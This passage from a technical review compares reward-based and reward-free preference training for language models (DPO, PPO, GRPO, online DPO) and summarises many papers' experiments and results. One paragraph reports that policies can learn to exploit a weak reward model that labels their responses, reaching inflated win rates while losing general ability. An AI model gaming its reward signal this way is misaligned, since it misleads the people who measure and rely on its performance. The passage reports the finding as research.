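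A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never generates a correct answer. Suppose every answer to a problem is either correct or incorrect, and a policy is built from the reference policy by multiplying the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct answer has risen by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.2, a probability of one in a billion rises to only about one in 7 million.

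The factor is small only when δ/β is small. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their experiments, and at that value a margin of 1 would allow an increase of about 10⁴³ times. But the theorem's conclusion about accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the factor, because any positive margin is enough for correct ranking.

They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but no known method finds them efficiently in large networks. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The DPO-trained policy then had to write one route for each of the 1,200 networks,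 and it got none right.

Ranking these pairs may have been easier than fully checking each route. The networks averaged about 17 of the 45 possible connections, so a route through the points in random order would use about six connections that don't exist. If the rejected routes were random, the model needed to detect only one of these errors. The experiment still shows that an implicit reward can be very accurate on a task that its policy cannot do.

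### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues explain the lower accuracy by the way each form of reward responds to a training step. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume that only the model's last layer changes. An explicit reward model represents each prompt and response as a vector h. After a step on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the reward of a new response y to a prompt x′ changes in proportion to

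⟨ h(x′, y), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩.

This inner product is positive when the new response's vector is closer in direction to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred answer should also gain reward, even if it shares no words with the original.

DPO's implicit reward depends on the exact wording of a response. Suppose a model answers a question with one word, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, and "no" and "never" 0.1 each. A small DPO step on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the model's raw score for "yes" by one unit and lowers its score for "no" by one unit. The other two scores don't change, but because the probabilities must sum to 1, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.6 units, that of "no" falls by 1.4, and those of "sure" and "never" fall by 0.4 each. "Sure" has lost reward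 although it means the same as "yes", and it has gained nothing relative to "never".

Their Theorem 2 generalises this example. If all the responses are one token long and training changes only the last layer, the implicit reward gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of words that were not in the training responses, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if its vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

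The effect was extreme in a small experiment on real models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers all expressed agreement. Razin and colleagues trained on only four preferred answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones, then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely". The explicit reward model ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of them correctly. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit reward higher for the wrong paraphrases. Training changed every layer of the models, so the effect does not depend on the simplifying assumption.

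A larger test used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Both forms of reward fit the training pairs almost perfectly. The table gives their average accuracy on new pairs.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
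| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Maths from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward model did better on familiar questions, whether or not the wording of the answers had changed. On maths and code, which are different subjects from the training data, the implicit reward did as well or better. Much of the implicit reward's lead on the RewardBench maths pairs comes from the explicit model barely beating random guessing.

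Training on maths instead of chat gave a similar pattern. The explicit reward model ranked 98.8% of the RewardBench maths pairs correctly, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. The implicit reward again did better on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%. Razin and colleagues explain why the implicit reward does worse on reworded answers, but leave its better results on new subjects to future work.

Two further tests with Llama-3.1-8B ruled out other explanations. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not close the gap, and neither did averaging the explicit reward model's vectors over the whole response, which makes it depend on intermediate tokens as the implicit reward does. In the six-model test, Razin and colleagues also tried a reward model with no scalar output. Its score is the probability the language model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether an answer is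 correct. It handled reworded answers about as well as the ordinary reward model, so the advantage doesn't depend on a scalar output.

### Whether both explanations can hold

The two explanations are compatible because they mainly concern different results. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why reward-based training produces better policies, while Razin and colleagues try to explain why explicit rewards rank responses more accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may contribute to the difference between policies. They suggest that sensitivity to wording could also contribute, since a DPO policy learns from its own implicit reward.

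The explanations disagree about why the implicit reward ranks less accurately. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of what it has to learn. The Hamiltonian test is evidence against their explanation, because writing was far harder than judging on that task, yet the implicit reward lost no accuracy. But both rewards were almost perfect on it. If the hypothesis is about how much data each reward needs, a better test would use few enough training examples that both still made mistakes.

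Online DPO barely helped on two tasks, only one of which helps distinguish the explanations. ROUGE-L measures shared words, so sensitivity to wording should do little harm on that task, and both explanations predict a small gap. The task with two-word summaries favours the generation-verification hypothesis, because shortening answers does not make an implicit reward less sensitive to wording, and Razin and colleagues' theorem even uses one-token answers. This evidence is weak, however, if most of the sampled summaries were the same.

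Neither explanation accounts for the implicit reward's better results on code. Comparing policies on new subjects would show whether this advantage carries over to the answers a DPO model writes, but Razin and colleagues measured only ranking accuracy.

### How much data a reward model saves

Shi and colleagues tested data efficiency on GPT-2-large, the small model from their misspecification tests. They trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which of two responses is better and which is safer. For both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. This agrees with their theory that a policy has a harder target to learn than a reward model does.

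Some of the difference may come from tuning. Shi and colleagues trained both models with the same settings and did not tune them extensively. Lin and colleagues searched for the best settings for each form and chose a learning rate five times lower for DPO than for the reward model. Swamy and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for DPO. A shared learning rate could therefore put DPO at a disadvantage.

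The UltraFeedback results also suggest that the accuracy gap shrinks with more data. With 2,000 training pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points on new pairs from the same dataset. With roughly 100,000 pairs, Lin and colleagues found a gap of 2.7 points for Gemma-2B, 2.6 points for Gemma-7B and no gap for Mistral-7B. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models, test pairs and training lengths.

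The gap in win rate that Swamy and colleagues measured did not shrink as the dataset grew. Under their hypothesis, the gap would vanish with unlimited data, and they conclude that 93,000 pairs are far too few to teach a policy everything it needs for summarisation. Alternatively, part of the gap may have come from fresh samples, whose benefit need not shrink as the number of human comparisons grows.

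None of these experiments shows how many extra comparisons DPO would need to match a reward model. A constant gap in win rate isn't enough to work this out, because the number also depends on how quickly DPO improves with more data. The largest model in any of the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the gap could be smaller or larger in bigger models. A larger policy might reduce the gap by coming closer to its complicated target. But a larger model may also have better internal representations of meaning, which could widen the gap because, according to Razin and colleagues, an explicit reward model relies on them to generalise.

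## Experiments on training with fresh samples from the model

The usual comparison of PPO with DPO changes both the reward model and the source of the responses, so it can't show which one causes a gap in performance. Several experiments isolate the effect of fresh responses by keeping the loss fixed and changing only the source of the responses.

New responses have no labels, so these experiments also need a labeller. If people labelled the old responses and a stronger language model labels the new ones, the two training sets differ in the information their labels provide as well as in the responses. The labeller also determines whether online DPO counts as reward-based or reward-free.

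### Changing only the source of the responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. The offline version trained a policy of 770 million parameters on these pairs. The online version first fitted a preference model of the same size to the same pairs. At each training step, the policy wrote new responses and this smaller model chose the preferred ones.

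Tang and colleagues used the golden model to judge the results. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning doesn't explain the lead, because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

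The online version was close to a reward-based method, although its learned model compared two responses instead of scoring each one. The gain in the first result could therefore have come from that model or from the new responses. To find out which, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, with its label, as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, since every update would be the same, so they shuffled the pairs. This kept the responses and labels but no longer matched each response to the version of the policy that wrote it.

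Offline training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. The preference model's labels were therefore not enough to produce the gain. The policy also had to be trained on responses at about the time it was likely to generate them. Light shuffling did no harm, so the timing didn't have to be exact.

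Better responses didn't help either. In another test, the final online policy generated both responses in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on its starting point. Training worked better on pairs with at least one response from the starting policy. A policy seems to learn little from a comparison between two excellent answers if it would rarely generate either of them.

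The experiment also complicates the findings on ranking accuracy, because it shows that a more accurate implicit reward does not necessarily mean a better policy. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies only about half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

The loss function caused part of the sensitivity to timing. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning responses, online training still led on most datasets, but shuffled online data did about as well. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as they increased the policy to 11 billion parameters. The policies were T5 models, which were already well behind the leading models in 2024.

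### When good responses are rare

A simple example shows why it could matter which version of the policy generates the training pairs. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001. The policy generates two responses, a perfect labeller picks the better one, and supervised training copies the winners exactly. The best response wins whenever it appears, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002. Training on more pairs from the original policy would leave it there. If the updated policy generates the pairs for each new round, the probability nearly doubles again in the second round and reaches 0.64 after ten. A best response that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.51 in the first round, so further rounds have less to add.

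*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in small decision problems, synthetic language tasks and two larger preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Fresh samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When the reference policy already favoured good responses, offline supervised training could be enough. A reward model trained on the offline data scored the new samples, so the on-policy methods were reward-based and used no extra human judgements.

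Tajwar and colleagues also distinguish fresh sampling from a negative gradient, their term for an update that lowers the probability of bad responses. PPO has both, offline DPO has only the negative gradient, and supervised training on the preferred responses in a fixed dataset has neither. Methods with at least one of the two generally did better than methods with neither, and the benefits added to each other. They explain that supervised training tries to cover all the good responses in the data, while the other methods can quickly concentrate probability on a few of them.

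Fresh samples can't help if the policy never produces a good answer. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 32.5% of the problems after training with an online variant of GRPO, slightly fewer than with the best offline methods. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% with the online variant, against 54.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% with DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model finding enough correct solutions to learn from. The online variant and DPO also use different losses, so the gap of about 8 points between them can't be attributed to sampling alone.

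Sometimes fresh samples make almost no difference. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares GRPO with an offline version of DPO that learns from groups of responses, all sampled from one fine-tuned checkpoint. With a single reward for search quality, GRPO reached a higher training reward, 0.750 against 0.732, but the scores for the final search rankings were 47.4 and 47.3. With a reward that had several parts, GRPO became unstable, and a corrected version produced much worse rankings. Tajwar and colleagues' account would fit the first result if the fine-tuned checkpoint already gave good answers often.

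*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO with equal numbers of labels, training a protein structure model whose predictions were scored by an oracle. With 100 labels, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,000, online training reached 0.708 on a measure of structural similarity, while offline training stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Unlike a reward model trained on old comparisons, the oracle gives new, accurate information about each sample.

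### Who labels the new pairs

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a reward-free method, which fits no reward model to preference data. At each step, the policy wrote two responses, and a large language model prompted to act as an annotator chose between them. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 in the experiment.

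Human raters compared online DPO with offline DPO trained on human labels.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online policy wrote longer answers, which raters often prefer, but on summarisation its answers also scored higher than others of the same length. A larger problem with the comparison is that the labeller changed along with the responses. PaLM 2-L's labels can carry much information that isn't in the human comparisons, so Swamy and colleagues' argument that relabelling adds no information doesn't apply.

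Guo and colleagues measured the labeller's effect by repeating the summarisation experiment with smaller annotators. Another model, Gemini Pro, judged the results.

| Annotator | Wins against offline DPO | Wins against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% | 87.5% |

When the annotator was no larger than the policy, online DPO on fresh responses did worse than offline DPO on old responses with human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving average quality scores of 3.41 to this online version and 3.46 to offline DPO. The result also depended on the task and the policy. On helpfulness, with PaLM 2-S as the policy, online DPO with the XS annotator beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time.

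Another test used a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's judgements. Online DPO with this reward model as the labeller beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so the DPO loss was not a disadvantage. But this version of online DPO won less than 30% of comparisons with a version that used PaLM 2-L as the labeller. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the responses used to train the reward model. The reward model may also have been a weaker judge than PaLM 2-L from the start.

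A labeller's quality depends on more than its size. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a dedicated reward model and a fine-tuned "weak teacher", each with about half a billion parameters, labelled fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy did much worse with the teacher's labels than with the reward model's.

Choosing which fresh pairs to label seems to matter less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared random pairs with an active method that selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large difference in implicit reward. The labellers were three reward models of varying strength and several versions of GPT-5, and the policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, although each cycle of selection and training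 took about 20 times as long. This suggests that ordinary samples from the policy are already informative enough, but the experiment doesn't measure the value of fresh samples because it had no offline version.

The same experiment shows how a weak labeller can make online training look successful. When DeBERTa, the weakest reward model, both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, win rates often exceeded 90%, but some of those policies lost more than 10 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, which lost an average of 0.4 points with selected pairs and 12.4 with random pairs, because some of the random-pair runs collapsed. Since a policy can learn to exploit the model that labels its responses, Oh and colleagues recommend checking general ability as well as win rate.

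### Dividing the gain between the samples and the reward model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested fresh samples and an explicit reward model separately and together. They trained Pythia-2.8B on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They trained the explicit reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same pairs as the policy. They then ran iterative DPO for three rounds, with eight new responses to each prompt.

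Their own method, DP3O, uses the explicit reward model without generating new responses. It replaces each label with a blend of the label and the probability that the reward model assigns to it. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a 70% chance of being better, and the label and this probability are weighted equally, the policy's target is 85%. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses.

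| Responses | Source of the training signal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original labels (offline DPO) | 63.3% |
| Fixed | Original labels and explicit reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0% |
| Fresh | Policy's implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Fresh | Explicit reward model's choice of winner | 72.7% |
| Fresh | Explicit reward model's probabilities | 74.3% |

Iterative DPO with the explicit reward model beat offline DPO by 9.4 points. Sampling fresh responses and labelling them with the implicit reward adds 3.5 points and keeps the method reward-free. Switching to the explicit reward model adds the other 5.9 and makes the method reward-based. In the opposite order, the explicit reward model adds 4.7 points on the fixed responses, and fresh responses add another 4.7. Fresh sampling therefore accounts for 37% to 50% of the gain, depending on which change is made first.

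Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the explicit model "a key factor", and the results support this. Their abstract also describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closed only half the gap. Closing even half seems to conflict with the results on Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, where a learned model's labels helped little on their own. One possible reason is that those labels gave only the winner of each pair, while DP3O also learns how likely each response is to win.

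The exact split may not carry over to other settings. The training set had only 4,700 prompts, and all policies used the same learning rate, which may have suited some methods better than others.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that an explicit reward model helps because it is less likely to memorise noise. They replaced the training labels with coin flips and trained both forms of reward on them for three epochs. DPO fitted the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit reward model did no better than guessing. The explicit model may simply have learned more slowly, rather than lacking the capacity to fit the labels. Both used the same learning rate, and an implicit reward can change faster because it adds up changes over every token in a response. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models also fitted their real training pairs almost perfectly.

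Training on fresh samples made results worse when too many of the original labels were wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO scored only 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. The reward model had learned little from such noisy data, and each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes.

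### How much of the gap fresh samples close

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the clearest answer because they labelled responses the same way throughout. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. An answer-checking program labelled the maths responses, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat responses. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In online DPO, the current policy wrote them at every step, and in semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy that was updated only every few steps wrote them. They also ran GRPO fully online.

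The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

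Online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on both maths tests and on AlpacaEval, and about three quarters of it on Arena-Hard. The differences between online DPO and GRPO on maths are within the margin of error. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both chat benchmarks.

Even the offline chat version learned from the reward model's scores, so all the chat versions are reward-based in the sense used here, and the reward model can't account for the gain from training online. The maths versions are neither reward-based nor reward-free, because their labels come from a program. On both chat and maths, the improvement over offline DPO comes from newer responses. The choice of loss mattered little once the responses were fresh. On maths, a version of DPO that compared every correct response with every incorrect one did no better than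 DPO on ordinary pairs, and neither did a combination of that loss with GRPO's.

Responses could also be somewhat out of date, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths, they updated the copy of the model that wrote responses only every 100 steps and scored 58.9% on Math500, as good as fully online training. They found that interval too unstable for chat and updated every 5 or 10 steps instead.

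These figures measure the gap between DPO and GRPO for one 8-billion-parameter model, and the experiment didn't include PPO. Offline DPO also had an advantage it often lacks in practice, because the responses it trained on came from the model being trained. Guo and colleagues did include standard RLHF, but human raters scored it no higher than offline DPO on summarisation (3.38 against 3.46), so this comparison can't show whether fresh samples help DPO catch up with RLHF. Xu and colleagues' tests of iterative DPO allow a more direct comparison with PPO.

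Training on fresh samples improves a policy only at what the labeller rewards. After online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together, with a program labelling maths and a reward model labelling chat, gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

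## Benchmark comparisons of complete training pipelines

A comparison of complete pipelines shows which recipe produced the better model, but rarely which part of the recipe was responsible.

### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran a much-cited early comparison of PPO and DPO, using Llama models that are now far behind the leading ones. They wanted to explain why DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks even though ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO.

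The dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B models trained on Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons, with GPT-4 choosing between their answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, with 28% ties, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with 36% ties. The difference was smaller when each model was compared with the dataset's preferred answers instead. PPO won 57% of those comparisons, and both versions of DPO won 55%.

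A reward model not used in training scored the supervised model 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO on this measure. Both iterative DPO and PPO use a reward model and the policy's own responses, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the optimiser, how recently the samples were generated, or tuning.

On SafeRLHF, the dataset's official evaluation models scored the answers. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, an officially released model.

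| Method | Helpfulness | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on the rate of safe answers, but PPO's answers were more helpful. Part of ordinary DPO's low helpfulness score comes from its training data. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer response as preferred otherwise. They then removed the pairs with two safe responses to raise DPO's safety rate, but those were the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness. A version of DPO that kept those pairs scored +2.46 on helpfulness, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO, starting from the same model, scored +4.47 on helpfulness, and 99.6% of its answers were safe.

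The code experiments used test cases instead of a learned reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise, and iterative DPO used the same tests to label its pairs. The results therefore compare ways of learning from a checkable reward and aren't evidence for or against reward models trained on preferences. The table gives the percentage of APPS programming problems that each Code Llama model solved with five attempts, for introductory, interview and competition problems in that order.

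| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at every level of difficulty with a 7B model, but solved more than twice as many competition problems with a 34B model. A likely reason is that a model trained with PPO learns nothing from a problem if every program it writes gets a reward of zero, and larger models succeed more often.

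Iterative DPO never beat the supervised model, although its labels were nearly perfect. The base model wrote the programs for the training pairs, and when none of them was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Many pairs therefore contrasted code from the dataset with the model's own. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that DPO matched GRPO on maths when the current policy wrote all the responses, so these pairs, rather than the DPO loss, may explain the poor result.

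CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, gave the most extreme result. The 34B model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0.0% after DPO. PPO also beat AlphaCode, a specialised system with 41 billion parameters, which solved 16.4%. The DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one epoch it produced meaningless fragments of code. The fall from 15.2% to zero means that DPO training failed, so the result doesn't show how well DPO works for programming when training succeeds.

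### The effects of data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which averaged 56.8 across six categories covering 11 benchmarks.

The choice of preference data mattered most. After DPO on each of 14 public datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Training on the Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which suggests that the site's volunteers often preferred less safe answers. The number of pairs mattered much less: HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0, and Anthropic's dialogues, with 158,530, scored 58.1. The best UltraFeedback result came from averaging separate ratings for different qualities of a response, while using a single overall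 rating gave 60.3. Most of the improvement was in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best models gained more than 8 points, and factual knowledge hardly changed.

A later paper on DPO data, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), also found that quality can matter more than quantity. Its mixture of public datasets, chosen with the help of reward scores, beat larger individual datasets.

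Ivison and colleagues compared the algorithms by training DPO policies and PPO's reward models on the same preference pairs. PPO also generated new responses to the prompts in those pairs, but it used no extra labels.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

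PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. PPO's score varied by up to 6.3 points depending on the dataset, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four.

The differences in individual categories were larger than the average and went in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but that lead came entirely from the Arena data, where PPO reduced safety much less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower on average. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through maths and reasoning problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

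They then tried to improve the reward model by training it on a larger mixture of datasets, increasing it to 70 billion parameters, or both. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the gain from using it to choose the best of 16 responses, and the results of PPO training with it.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Maths after PPO | Overall score after PPO |
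|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, larger mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, larger mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All three new reward models did better in direct tests, but only one led to a better policy overall, with a gain of 0.6 points that came mostly from maths. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score led to the worst policy of the four. Accuracy on preference pairs therefore predicted the results of PPO poorly, as Tang and colleagues found for offline training.

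The choice of prompts for PPO had the smallest general effect. Adding maths and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall score with every reward model. Prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. DPO could not have used these prompts without new preference labels.

The best PPO model beat the best DPO model by 1.8 points, but the algorithm does not account for all of that gain. PPO used a 70B reward model that started from a larger pre-trained network than the 13B policy, so it could supply knowledge that the DPO model never received.

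Ivison and colleagues found a similar ranking with Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. They write at one point that DPO did better than PPO here, but their scores show the opposite. Adding the maths and coding prompts lowered the score with the 70B reward model to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3, so one change to the training recipe could remove PPO's advantage.

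### The opposite result in the first DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO did better than PPO when both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model and learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, at the best sampling temperature for each. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model was trained on, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

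The dialogue experiment has no useful PPO result. Rafailov and colleagues tested a PPO model that others had trained on Anthropic's data, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

Shi and colleagues suggest that PPO lost because of a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. Under their theory, DPO can outperform PPO in those conditions. They attribute the results of Ivison and colleagues to a good reward model and those of Xu and colleagues to a perfect reward signal. A perfect signal fits Xu and colleagues' code experiments but not their SafeRLHF experiments, where PPO relied on a learned reward.

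Another experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In that case the reward was exact, so PPO's optimisation must have fallen short. Better tuning might have helped, since Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depended heavily on details such as batch size.

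### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used the same reward model for PPO, GRPO and on-policy DPO in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. All three methods were reward-based and used the policy's own responses, so the comparison is mainly between optimisers. GRPO gave the best overall results.

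Having the models write out their reasoning before answering also helped with all three optimisers. With GRPO, it raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 8 points, including a rise from 35.8 to 44.0 for the model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that the ranking of methods can change with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the online variant of GRPO led on GSM8K, and SimPO was the worst of the main methods trained offline. At 7 billion, SimPO was the best of the five offline methods, with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. Supervised fine-tuning came last with 76.4%, barely above the untrained model's 75.8%. The 7B test included no online method, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

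The differences between methods also nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, the training task, but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 points apart on general reasoning benchmarks. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at maths problems, so these results may not apply to human preferences.

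Some comparisons measure properties other than answer quality. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. They tested for covert racial bias by comparing the traits and jobs each model associated with speakers of African American English and Standard American English. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert bias much, although bias towards explicitly named racial groups was easier to change. Barnhart and colleagues suspect the covert bias comes from pre-training, which would explain why the choice of method made little difference.

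RLOO used a ready-made reward model in that experiment, so it had information that DPO and ORPO lacked. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy on the same human preferences, but none of these three newer comparisons did.

### How little separates the direct methods

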